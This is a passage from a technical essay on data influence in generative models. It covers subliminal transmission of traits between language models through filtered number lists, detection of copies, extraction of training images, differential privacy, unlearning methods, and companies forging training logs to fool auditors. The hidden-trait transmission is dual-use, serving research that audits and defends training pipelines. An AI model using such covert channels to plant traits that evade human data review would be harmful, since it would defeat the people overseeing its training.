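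### How much the shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also failed to pass preferences between language models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the models must share starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of small language models. Some versions share starting weights but saw their training text in different orders, and others have different starting weights. They trained thousands of students on filtered numbers and counted how many named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group.

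| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the students that shared neither beat the controls far more often than expected by chance, and one gained 61.1 points. A shared start is therefore not necessary, though it made the effect much stronger in this family. In OLMo, another family of language models, a shared start gave no such advantage. The median gain there was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 for models with the same start but different text, and 3.4 for models with different starts but the same text.

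To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40–92% of the effect survived, but in OLMo only 5–36% did. In earlier experiments on models trained to follow instructions, similar changes had largely removed the effect. So the preference is encoded partly in how often each number appears and partly in how the numbers are arranged, in proportions that depend on the model.

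The idea of usable information describes this well. The numbers contain information about the teacher's favourite animal, which a student with the same weights can use by training on them but a human reader can't. A company that checked its training data by reading it would therefore find nothing to remove.

Long and Paulo (2026), in the preliminary research note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, went further and used no teacher. They drew numbers at random, estimated how training on each one would push a model towards naming a chosen animal, and trained a new copy of the model with some of the numbers left out. This changed the animal that the model named. The preference came from the researchers' choice of which numbers to leave out, since the numbers were random. But that choice could work only because individual numbers had some influence on an unrelated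 answer. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds, so no single list of numbers would favour the same animal in all of them.

Sensor noise in a photograph might have similar small effects, in a different direction for each model. Pictures generated by another model are a closer parallel. Suppose the company trains its next image generator on pictures from the current one, starting from the same weights. To remove the effect of the fog picture, z_1, somebody might ask the company to delete every generated image of a bridge in fog. The experiments with numbers and digits raise the possibility that the remaining images, of cats or kitchens, would still pass on some of what the current generator learned from z_1.

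## When one image counts as a copy of another

The company would need a way to measure resemblance before it could delete every generated image that resembles the fog picture, z_1. Achille and colleagues discuss three kinds of distance between images: geometric, perceptual and conceptual. For each kind, it is easy to find two images whose measured distance is very different from how far apart a person would judge them to be.

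*Geometric distance* compares two images pixel by pixel. If a and b each consist of d colour values between 0 and 1, a common version is

distance = √[(1/d) Σ_k (a_k − b_k)²].

Identical images have a distance of 0, and an all-black image and an all-white one have a distance of 1, the largest possible. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The distance between the original and the shifted picture is therefore also 1, although the two look the same.

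*Perceptual distance* converts each image into low-level features, φ, that imitate the early stages of human vision, and measures the distance between those features, ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖. Two images should be close if people can't tell them apart, so the striped pictures would no longer be a problem. But a pencil tracing of a photograph of the bridge has none of the photograph's colours and few of its textures, so it may be far from the photograph, although anyone could see that one came from the other.

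*Conceptual distance*, ‖ψ(a) − ψ(b)‖, compares two images using features, ψ, that a network has learned in order to capture what an image shows. In the 2023 version of their paper, Achille and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The pencil tracing would probably be close to the photograph, but two tourists' photographs of the bridge would probably also be close to each other, even though neither tourist copied the other. Verma, Rassin and colleagues note in *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025) that CLIP and similar networks also can't reliably distinguish two similar faces or the styles of two artists.

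Geometric distance includes all the nuisance detail in a photograph, while conceptual distance leaves out most of it, including details that distinguish one photographer's picture from another's. A copier could also exploit learned distances, because changes too small to notice can make two images far apart by that measure. Achille and colleagues say more robust distances are possible.

### Where to set the threshold

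A distance d gives a rule for identifying copies once someone chooses a threshold r and counts every output x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r as a copy of x. Achille and colleagues imagine the owner of a collection who offers to license it to a company that already has an image generator, on the condition that all generated images stay further than r from the collection. If some of the company's existing images fall within r, the owner is claiming control over images that the company made without the collection.

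In the bridge example, if r is large enough to cover a photograph taken a few steps along the viewing platform, each tourist's claim extends to hundreds of other tourists' pictures.

A smaller r would reduce this problem but miss some real copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) used a geometric threshold of 0.15 to look for copies among images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, and found 94. Visual inspection of the 1,000 most suspicious images found 13 near-copies that the threshold had missed.

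A single threshold can be too loose and too tight at once. With the small pictures of CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues tried a strict threshold of 0.05, and nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes. One genuine copy had a distance of 0.07, so the threshold would have missed it. A perceptual measure and CLIP were no more reliable on these pictures. The researchers therefore compared each generated image's nearest training image with its other neighbours:

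score = (distance to the training image) / (½ × average distance to the 50 nearest training images).

A low score suggests copying. The genuine copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else, so with an average distance of 0.2, its score would be 0.7. A generated sky was only 0.06 from the nearest training image, but many other skies were about as close, so with an average distance of 0.07, its score would be 1.7.

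This protects unusual pictures more than ordinary ones. A generated image could count as a copy of the fog picture at a distance that would be too large for a tourist's picture. But the score fails for heavily repeated pictures. If all 50 nearest training images are copies of one photograph, a near-perfect reproduction of it scores about 2, much as a generic sky does.

The owner's only mistake in the licensing example is to treat resemblance as enough to establish copying. A rule that also required the generator to have trained on the work would clear the company. But under that rule we still couldn't tell which tourist's picture was copied, because the generator trained on all of them.

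### Synthetic flowers

Achille and colleagues propose using these distances before training, in a method they call *dataset emulation*. The company trains a generator on the original collection and uses it to make synthetic pictures. It either discards pictures that come too close to an original or trains the generator to avoid making them. It then trains the final model on the synthetic pictures alone. Simple cases don't need a generator. For example, a program can replace every phone number in a text with a random one.

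They tried this on Oxford Flowers, a collection of flower photographs, and kept the synthetic pictures far from the originals in CLIP distance. The results looked like new photographs of flowers, but a classifier trained on them identified only 52% of flowers correctly, compared with 96% for one trained on the real photographs.

Achille and colleagues blame the gap on flaws in synthetic images that people don't notice but that affect training. If they are right, the gap may well be smaller now, because generators have improved a great deal since 2023. But the comparison didn't include synthetic flowers made without the distance requirement, so the requirement may have caused some of the gap. CLIP distance reflects what an image shows, and a flower classifier needs much the same information. Pushing the synthetic images away from the originals could therefore remove what makes a foxglove recognisable,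 however good the generator is.

Protected content is therefore easiest to separate from useful content when it is useless for the task, as a phone number usually is. An artist's style is the hardest to separate because it may be what the generator's customers want.

Even when emulation succeeds, it controls only how closely the synthetic flowers resemble the originals. The generator that made them was trained on the originals, and the experiments with number lists in the previous section suggest that data can pass on a model's traits without looking like anything the model trained on.

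### Extracting training pictures

When an output looks like a training picture, people often infer that the model must have got it from that picture. The best support for this inference comes from experiments in which researchers recover training pictures from *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, which had trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most repeated images and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. A generator normally produces a different picture from each random start, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly the same, the researchers suspected that the model was reproducing a training picture. They found the 94 copies by comparing these suspected reproductions with the originals. Most of the pictures they extracted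 were photographs of a recognisable person, and the rest were mainly products, logos and posters.

A Stable Diffusion image has 786,432 colour values, so a close match in a detailed picture is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The training data almost certainly influenced the matching outputs. But most of the extracted pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training set, so the influence probably came from the copies as a group.

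The search concentrated on repeated pictures, so it can't show that repetition is necessary for copying. Nasr and colleagues therefore also looked for copies of unusual pictures. They found no copies of the 10,000 most unusual training pictures in Stable Diffusion's output. With Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on fewer images, they tried 500 and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training set.

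Models trained on small collections copy more often. The researchers trained 16 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images, which included copies of 1,280 training pictures. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates before training reduced that number to 986, so repetition explained only part of the copying. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this test relied on a known training set that the researchers could search.

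Another experiment came closer to measuring influence directly. The researchers hid the left half of each of 100 pictures and asked models to fill it in. Models that had trained on the picture produced reconstructions much closer to the original than models that had not. This comparison shows that training on the picture affected the output, which resemblance alone cannot show.

### Different training sets, the same pictures

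The best evidence against inferring influence from resemblance is in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023). They removed near-duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces, shrank the pictures to 80 by 80 pixels, and trained diffusion models in pairs, with no picture shared between the two training sets. Both models in a pair then generated a face from the same random noise.

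| Pictures in each set | What the two models produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training pictures |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training picture, with some distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face, unlike the pictures in either training set |

With 100,000 pictures each, the models produced faces that closely matched each other's, although they shared no training data. If two companies had owned the models, each might have accused the other of copying. The licensing example of Achille and colleagues is realistic because a generator can produce a close match for a picture that had no influence on it.

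The training data still mattered. A model trained on bedrooms would have produced bedrooms, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues confirmed with a second collection. The model needed a large set of faces, but a different large set worked almost equally well, so no single face could have mattered much to most outputs.

From some starting noise, the two models began along similar paths but ended with different faces. Larger pictures required more training data, though the amount didn't rise in proportion to the picture's size.

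The bedroom models already agreed closely with one another when each was trained on 20,000 pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, while the CIFAR-10 models, trained on 25,000 pictures of the same size, copied hundreds of them. One likely reason for the difference is that CIFAR-10 is much more varied, with everything from frogs to lorries. Another is that Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked at typical outputs, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched a million images for copies, which a model can produce occasionally even if nearly all its pictures are new.

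A collection of several million photographs may likewise include only a few pictures of some subjects. For those subjects, the generator may behave more like a model trained on 100 faces than one trained on 100,000.

### When copying begins

It is surprising that diffusion models produce anything new, because training them to recover clean pictures from noisy ones rewards copying. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best possible answer for a given training set is a weighted average of the training pictures,

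Σ_i a_i x_i, with a_i proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − x_i‖² / 2σ²),

where x̃ is the noisy picture, x_i a training picture and a_i its share of the average. Suppose there are only two training pictures, at distances of 10 and 12 from the noisy one. (These are total distances, not averages per colour value.) With σ = 10, their shares are 55% and 45%, and the answer is a blur of both. With σ = 2, the nearer picture's share is 99.6%. As the noise shrinks, the average becomes a single training picture, so a model that learned this rule perfectly could only produce copies.

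In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain that diffusion models usually don't copy their training images because they learn to generate good images before copying begins. They trained models with about four million weights on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. The models began to generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. They began to copy after roughly 300 steps per image in the set, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. A developer who stops training between these two points gets good images without copies. With fewer than about 330 images, copying begins before the faces are good, so there is no such interval.

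Copying began later with more pictures even when the researchers used the whole set at every step, so that each picture came up equally often whatever the size of the set. So larger sets don't delay copying only because the model trains on each picture less often. The researchers' explanation is that the perfect rule has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular pictures. Networks learn smooth functions first. For a simplified network, Bonnaire and colleagues derive that the time needed to learn the jagged part grows in proportion to the number of pictures. If the set is large enough relative to the number of weights, the network can't learn the jagged part at all, however long it trains.

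The exact numbers apply only to these models. Most developers use a different optimiser from the one in the face experiments, and in tests on artificial data the more common one reached both stages in far fewer steps. The theory also concerns the set as a whole, so it doesn't predict which pictures a model will copy first.

Bonnaire and colleagues counted an output as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This measure also has a gap, because an output halfway between two of the riverbank shots would be equally far from both and would not count as a copy of either.

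### How many pictures a likeness takes

A generator can imitate a person or a style without copying any picture. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly him, but even the closest training pictures were at a geometric distance of more than 0.3 from it. Verma and colleagues call this *imitation* and define the *imitation threshold* as the smallest number of training pictures that makes a person or style recognisable in the outputs.

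To find the threshold, Verma and colleagues compared many people and artists within existing generators, rather than using the more direct method of training many generators with different numbers of pictures of one person. They chose 400 names in each of four groups and estimated how many training pictures showed each person or style. They then generated 1,000 images for each name and used networks specialised in faces or artistic style to measure how closely the images matched the training pictures. The threshold is the number of training pictures at which the average match suddenly improves.

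| Generator | Pictures in its training collection | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

To check the method, the researchers trained models on varying numbers of pictures of new subjects. The thresholds they found were within 10% of the estimates. For an earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), they asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities. The threshold correctly predicted whether people saw a likeness in 82.5% of cases.

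The method assumes that every picture of a subject contributes equally, which is doubtful. The earlier version describes a celebrity whom the generator imitated poorly despite 706 training pictures, well above the threshold. Only six of them showed her alone. Counts can also be too low when captions use different versions of a name. The actress Thandiwe Newton appeared to have only 172 pictures, too few to explain the generator's good likeness of her, but another 12,177 were captioned "Thandie Newton".

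A threshold for a whole group can't settle a claim about one artist. These figures also apply only to a generator's original training. Other methods adapt an already trained generator to imitate a subject from very few pictures.

The thresholds also make individual influence harder to interpret. Suppose a style became recognisable at exactly 300 pictures. In a collection with 300, removing any one of them would make the style unrecognisable, so every picture would seem decisive. If the collection had 301, no single picture would seem decisive, because the style would still be recognisable without it. In both cases, the generator would have learned the style from all of the pictures.

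### Tracing shape, colour and style

Newer methods try to attribute separate features of an output instead of the whole picture. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* describes one for diffusion models. To isolate colour in an image of a red triangle, it runs the network twice on the same noisy picture, once asking for red and once for another colour. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in the network's internal activity should reflect the colour. The method records how this difference changes as the network removes the noise. It does the same for every training picture and ranks them by how similar their records are to that of the output.

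*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* reports a test of a generator trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. For a red triangle, the ideal sources are blue triangles for the shape and red circles for the colour. The top-ranked picture had the right shape in 91.2% of cases and the right colour in 90.8%. An older method found the colour almost every time, but its top-ranked picture never had the right shape. In a harder test with paintings in five styles, the top-ranked picture had the right style in 90% of cases but the right object in only 30%.

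These scores are seriously limited because the method can score well just by finding pictures that resemble the output. A red circle counts as a correct source because it is red, whether or not the generator would have produced a different red without it. The paper leaves stronger tests of causation to future work. Retraining without the top-ranked pictures would be a better test, provided the researchers removed enough of them that the remaining red circles could not supply the same colour.

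### What the generator would miss

The thousand tourists' pictures of the bridge probably matter most, as a group, to an image generator. The other six photographs are far fewer than the 200 to 700 images that a generator seems to need for a face or a style. Verma and colleagues didn't test buildings, so the number for a bridge could be quite different. But if it is similar, the generator could lose a few hundred of the tourists' pictures and still draw the bridge, and would fail only after losing most of them.

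The generator could probably draw the bridge in fog without training on z_1, the fog picture, just as the generator in the experiment with shapes could draw a red triangle without any in its training set. An output that merely shows the same bridge in similar fog is therefore weak evidence that z_1 had any influence. Reproducing an accidental detail, such as the ragged edge of a fog bank or the position of a lorry on the deck, would be much stronger evidence, because a generator trained without z_1 would be very unlikely to produce the same detail. So nuisance details, which don't help a generator draw bridges, can be the best evidence of where a picture came from.

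The riverbank shots are the hardest to judge. Five near-copies make the generator more likely to reproduce the image than one would, but most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100. If all five were deleted, the generator might still be able to produce the view from the riverbank, if the other photographs were enough for it to reconstruct the bridge's appearance.

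The stranger at the railing appears in only one picture, and presumably no caption names them, so the generator is unlikely to have learned to draw them on request. Their face would most likely appear only if the generator reproduced that tourist's photograph almost whole. This is unlikely for one picture among several million, but the three pictures recovered from Imagen show that it can happen.

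## Guarantees that an example has left little or no trace

A company can't check every photograph in its collection to see whether its generator might one day reproduce it. It can instead choose a method of training, or of altering a trained model, with a mathematical guarantee that no photograph makes much difference. Most of these guarantees compare two random models, M and M′, and require that

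Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[M′ ∈ T] + δ

for every set T of possible models, and also with M and M′ exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely for one model as for the other. The second number, δ, is usually tiny and lets very rare outcomes exceed that ratio.

*Differential privacy* applies the inequality before training. M is the model trained on S, and M′ is the model trained on S_-i. The inequality must hold for every possible training set and every example in it. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every training step.

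*Unlearning* applies the inequality after training, with M as the altered model and M′ as the retrained model or something like it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, call a method certified if the inequality holds for every possible *forget set* (the examples to be removed). They allow M′ to come from any reference procedure that uses only the remaining data.

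Under the second definition, a company usually can't satisfy a removal request by leaving its model unchanged. Suppose two companies have the same collection, except that each has one photograph the other lacks. Once each has removed its extra photograph, both models must be close to the same reference model, and therefore to each other. If neither company changed its model, the two could be this close only if training had already limited the effect of one photograph.

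### What ε promises for one example and for a group

Suppose an observer who knows both possible training sets tests the model for the fog picture, z_1, much as the analyst did in the account of f-influence. The test has a false-alarm rate of α. If T is the set of models for which the test reports the picture, the inequality says that the test detects it, when it was used, with probability at most

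e^ε α + δ.

With ε = 1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0, this is 0.136, so a test that is wrong 5% of the time when the picture is absent can be right at most 13.6% of the time when it is present. An f-influence curve describes one example, whereas differential privacy sets a limit for every example.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Removing two examples takes two steps, each of which can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, so a group of k examples has a limit of e^{kε} α when δ is zero. With the same settings, this gives 37% for two examples and 100.4% for three. From three examples on, the bound says nothing, since no probability exceeds 100%. (Exchanging M and M′ gives a separate limit, but for three examples it is 95.3%, which is hardly reassuring.)

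The five riverbank shots, z_2 to z_6, are therefore too many. To keep the bound below 100% for the thousand tourists' pictures, the company would need an ε below 0.003 for each picture. The true chance of detection may be much lower than these worst-case limits, but the guarantee doesn't show that it is.

*User-level* privacy avoids the problem by treating all of one person's data as a single example. The training method limits the effect of the whole set, however many pictures it contains. Achille and colleagues point out that the company must know the groups before it trains. It could easily group the riverbank photos by uploader, but that wouldn't help someone in the background of several strangers' photos. Grouping by the people shown would help them, but not a homeowner whose house appears in many tourists' pictures. Achille and colleagues doubt that the developer of a large model can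 group its images in every way that might matter later, and there may be no single right grouping.

### Close in probability, similar in appearance

The inequality compares a generator trained with a photograph to one trained without it, rather than comparing the generator's output to the photograph. If a generator trained without z_1 would often draw the bridge in similar fog, a private generator trained on z_1 may do so too. The guarantee would still hold even though both models produce images that look like z_1.

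Differential privacy gives much better protection against reproducing accidental details. Suppose a generator trained without the stranger's photograph has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever producing that face. With ε = 1, training on the photograph can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a billion, plus δ.

Between these cases, it is hard to say what a given ε means for someone looking at the pictures. With ε = 1, a kind of image that makes up 20% of one generator's output could make up as much as 54% of the other's, a difference most users would notice. Achille and colleagues warn that ε may have to be extremely small to guarantee that the two models' outputs look alike to people.

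### The cost of private training

Noise protects rare examples by preventing the model from relying on them, which also makes it less accurate. Suppose a classifier trained without a hospital's only X-ray of a rare disease would recognise the disease in a new patient 5% of the time. Training on the X-ray with ε = 1 can raise this to at most 13.6%, by the same arithmetic as for the observer's test. More data on common diseases would not change this limit.

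We can also work out how much a private classifier can memorise. When δ is zero, no example can have a memorisation score above

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which is 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.24 for ε = 0.5. Feldman and Zhang estimated that 32% of ImageNet's training images had scores of at least 0.3 in an ordinary classifier. With ε = 0.5, none could. If the long-tail argument is right, some loss of accuracy on rare kinds of image is unavoidable, and Achille and colleagues note that under-represented groups of people may bear much of it.

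The loss also depends on how much of the training data needs protection. A developer can train normally on data that nobody is likely to withdraw and add noise only when training on the rest. In 2024 Achille and colleagues wrote that private training was untested on models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they considered it a worthwhile standard for judging other methods.

### Retraining all or part of the model

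Retraining without the forget set removes its influence exactly, without needing ε or δ. It also takes the most computation of any method, and customers may want the old model back, as some of Soatto's did. Saving copies of the model during training helps only if the unwanted example first came up late. If training makes ten passes over the data in random order, an average example first appears halfway through the first pass, so restarting from just before that point saves only about 5% of the work.

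*Sharded* training limits how far each example's influence can spread. The developer divides the data into separate portions, called shards, trains a submodel on each, and combines the submodels' outputs. To remove an example, the developer retrains or drops only the submodel that used it. The best-known version is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares it to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks and using each friend's bricks in only one wall, so that only that wall has to come down when a friend wants their bricks back.

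With 20 shards of equal size, removing one photograph means retraining on a twentieth of the data. Removing several means more retraining if they are spread across shards. If the company assigned photographs to shards at random, the five riverbank shots would occupy between four and five shards on average. The tourists' pictures would almost certainly be in all 20, so removing them would mean retraining everything. Putting each contributor's pictures in one shard would keep the riverbank shots together, but the tourists' pictures would still be spread out because they come from many contributors.

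Each submodel also learns from less data. A random split would give each one about 50 of the thousand tourists' pictures, far fewer than the 200 to 700 that earlier generators needed to imitate a face or a style. If a bridge needs a similar number, the submodels might all fail to learn to draw it, although a single model trained on all the pictures could. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a rival method in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*. They object that sharding breaks up relationships between examples and that retraining even one shard can take too long when requests are frequent. Combining many submodels also takes more storage and makes the system slower to respond.

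SAFE, a method that Dukler and colleagues published in 2023, improves this tradeoff. It chooses the contents of the shards more carefully and trains small add-ons to a shared network instead of complete submodels, which makes thousands of shards practical. Achille and colleagues reproduce a comparison of SAFE, SISA and a third method on seven image-classification tasks. Sharding cut the computation needed for a removal to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the classifiers made more errors as the computation fell. The shared network has to be trained on data that the developer expects never to remove, because retraining a shard doesn't erase anything the shared network learned.

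### Forgetting by adding noise

In 2020, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed altering a trained model's weights and adding noise to hide whatever the alteration failed to remove. They aim to limit the information about the forget set that someone could still extract from the weights. They measure this information by a KL divergence between the altered model and a model trained without the forget set.

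Take the ten numbers from an earlier section, nine 5s and one 15, whose mean is 6 with the 15 and 5 without it. An influence function predicts that removing the 15 lowers the weight by 0.9, to 5.1. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both the altered weight and the retrained one. The information left is

½ × (5.1 − 5)² / 0.5² = 0.02 nats,

compared with 2 nats if we add the noise without first correcting the weight. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms could detect the uncorrected model 64% of the time but the corrected one only 7.4% of the time. Reaching 0.02 nats by noise alone would take a standard deviation of 5, which would make the model useless.

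A better estimate of influence therefore allows less noise and preserves more accuracy, but it takes more computation. In a deep network, nobody knows the remaining error without retraining it. Achille and colleagues say developers can calculate a strong guarantee for simple models but have to test how well the forgetting worked in complex ones.

The method also uses the Fisher information matrix to find which weights matter for the remaining data, and tries to put the noise where it does the least harm. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested it on a small set of CIFAR-10 images, with five classes and 200 training images per class. The altered network classified 88.8% of test images correctly, compared with 94.8% for the retrained one. On the remaining training images, it scored 92.7%, compared with almost 100%.

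Many methods save computation by leaving out the noise and the curvature. They take training steps in reverse, raising the loss on the forget set. Liu and colleagues derive such a method from influence functions, by working out which new example would cancel the old one. With the ten numbers and a learning rate of 0.1, one reverse step on the 15 moves the weight from 6 to 5.1, which matches the influence function's estimate. But a second step moves it to 4.11, well past the retrained value of 5, because the loss on the 15 has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues call this over-forgetting and add a correction based on the remaining data.

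### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that comparing weights can't show whether a model has forgotten anything. The toy model's weight of 5 could have come from photographs with brightness scores of 2, 4 and 9, or from 4, 5 and 6. Suppose the model learned from the first set and its owner has to make it forget the photograph that scored 9. Training without that photograph could also produce a weight of 5, so judged by its weight, the model has already forgotten it and the owner doesn't have to do anything.

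Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to records of the whole training run. Suppose the company logs the weights at every step and the batch that produced them, so that an inspector can repeat each step. To hide a photograph, the company can look for a batch without it that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. It then enters that batch in the log and leaves the logged weights unchanged. They call this *forging*.

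Large batches make forging easier, because their average gradients differ less. If single examples' gradients have a total variance of σ², the average over a batch of b random examples has a variance of σ²/b. The chance that it lies further than τ from the expected gradient is then at most

σ² / (bτ²).

With σ = 1, b = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, this is 10%, so two random batches will usually have gradients within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches and unlimited fresh data, a company can forge a log to any accuracy short of perfect.

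They also tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew many random batches that excluded the unwanted image and kept the one that best reproduced the recorded step. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step typically differed from the recorded ones by about 0.000001. When they could choose from only 1,000 images in total, the error was still below 0.0001.

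Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a company can prove it only by letting others inspect what it did. This applies to certified methods too, because a certificate guarantees nothing if the company didn't run the certified algorithm. They seem right that a single list of weights can't show which process produced it, and the definitions based on ε and δ already compare procedures rather than single models. However, their argument shows only that an inspector who sees just the final weights can't tell whether the company retrained the model or did nothing. It doesn't show that doing nothing is as good as retraining.

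### Can an inspector catch a forged log?

The replies to Thudi and colleagues mostly concern the log. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the error that arises from repeating the training steps in an honest log. For the digit-reading network, repeating steps on the same type of graphics processor changed the weights by about 0.00000001, because the computer doesn't always add numbers in the same order. The forged steps of Thudi and colleagues had errors about 100 times larger.

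Suliman and colleagues then forged training steps in four kinds of network. When they had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest error from honest training in two common number formats, and at least 100 times as large in a less precise format. An inspector who knew what errors to expect would easily notice the difference.

The results are less reassuring when only one example must be removed, which is the case that matters for most deletion requests. The other examples in the batch can stay, so the forger has much less to imitate. In the least precise format, with batches of 100, the forged errors were sometimes no larger than honest ones. In other settings they were between ten and nearly 100,000 times as large. Forging worked best when the model already fitted the example well, because the example's gradient was then close to zero. But the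 forger must replace the example every time it appears in the log, including early in training, when its gradient is usually large.

Choosing what error to tolerate is also difficult. According to Suliman and colleagues, earlier work by Baluta and colleagues would accept none, since the same software on the same hardware can repeat a calculation exactly. Suliman and colleagues also got zero error that way, but when they moved the calculation to a different graphics processor, the error rose to about 0.000001, as large as in the forgeries of Thudi and colleagues. An inspector without the original hardware might therefore reject an honest company or accept a dishonest one.

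Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how many possible examples could stand in for the one removed. They prove that, under certain conditions, the volume of suitable stand-ins shrinks at least as fast as

τ^((d−r)/2),

where τ is the tolerated difference in gradient, d is the number of values in an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of ten billion. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which Dixit and colleagues think an inspector could detect with statistical tests.

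This is a good argument against invented stand-ins, but a collection may already contain ordinary pictures that could serve as stand-ins. If it has two identical copies of a photograph, the company can replace one with the other in the log without any error. An inspector could catch this only by checking how often each picture appeared. The riverbank shots are not identical, but a network that barely responds to the gull might produce very similar gradients for them.

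Cryptography may offer a way to check the procedure without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they did a calculation correctly while keeping its inputs secret. The system includes defences against two known ways of forging batches.

### Auditing an unlearning procedure

An auditor who can run the company's procedure many times can test a claim about ε directly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside a pool of 4,500 images from CIFAR-100 and repeated the following steps:

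1. Choose half of the pool at random and train a model on those images together with the rest of the collection.
2. Apply the unlearning method to the chosen half.
3. Examine the altered model and guess which images had been in that half, skipping the doubtful ones.

If the method had worked perfectly, the guesses would have been no better than chance. The researchers used the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

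Training further on the remaining data gave a lower bound of 81.5. Taking reverse steps on the forget set and then training on the remaining data gave 79.5. A method based on the Hessian did worst, with a lower bound of 142.5. Its inventors had proved a guarantee for it, but the proof assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere, which isn't true of the network in the test. Two methods whose guarantees do apply to deep networks had bounds near zero.

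These numbers are for a whole forget set of 2,250 images. An ε of 80 is far too large to guarantee anything about the set, but we can't infer from it how much of a trace any one image left. Divided evenly among the images, it would be less than 0.04 each.

A low bound is also weak evidence that a method works. One of the certified methods had a bound near zero even when its guarantee was as loose as ε = 100,000. Either the method removes far more of an example's influence than its guarantee requires, or the audit fails to detect most of what remains. To investigate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested three simpler problems in which the loss curves upwards everywhere. In two of the three, the audit's bound came much closer to the guarantee, but that doesn't show which explanation holds for deep networks. The bound can also change with the data. On a collection of Shakespeare's lines, the method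 with reverse steps had a bound of only 0.17.

### Why a wrong answer doesn't show forgetting

A model that has forgotten a picture can still classify it correctly. Achille and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must forget one photograph of a dog. It should still label the photograph as a dog, because a classifier trained without it would do so too.

Hsu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then removed half of the images in one class. The original network classified all of the removed images correctly, and a network retrained without them still got 90.5% right. Networks treated with two popular unlearning methods got only 38.6% and 33.6% right, and their accuracy on test images fell by five to seven percentage points. These two methods produced the behaviour furthest from the retrained network's, yet they would rank as the most successful if methods were judged by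 how many removed images the network got wrong.

A model's unusual failures can reveal which examples someone wanted removed. If a classifier recognises nearly every dog but calls one ordinary dog a cat, an observer may suspect that this dog was in the forget set. Achille and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Foster and colleagues show a related problem in a simple two-dimensional example, where training a classifier to mislabel one point ruined the boundary between the classes.

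Matching the retrained network's accuracy doesn't prove that the removed examples left no trace, either. One method tested by Hsu and colleagues produced a network that got 86% of the removed images right and came within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained network on test images. But when both networks were then trained on the removed images, the altered network learned them in a single pass through the data, while the retrained network took about 17. The altered network had probably kept something that made relearning easy.

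### What remains around a forgotten example

Hsu and colleagues also looked for traces by altering the removed images too slightly for people to notice. They define *residual knowledge* around an image as the ratio
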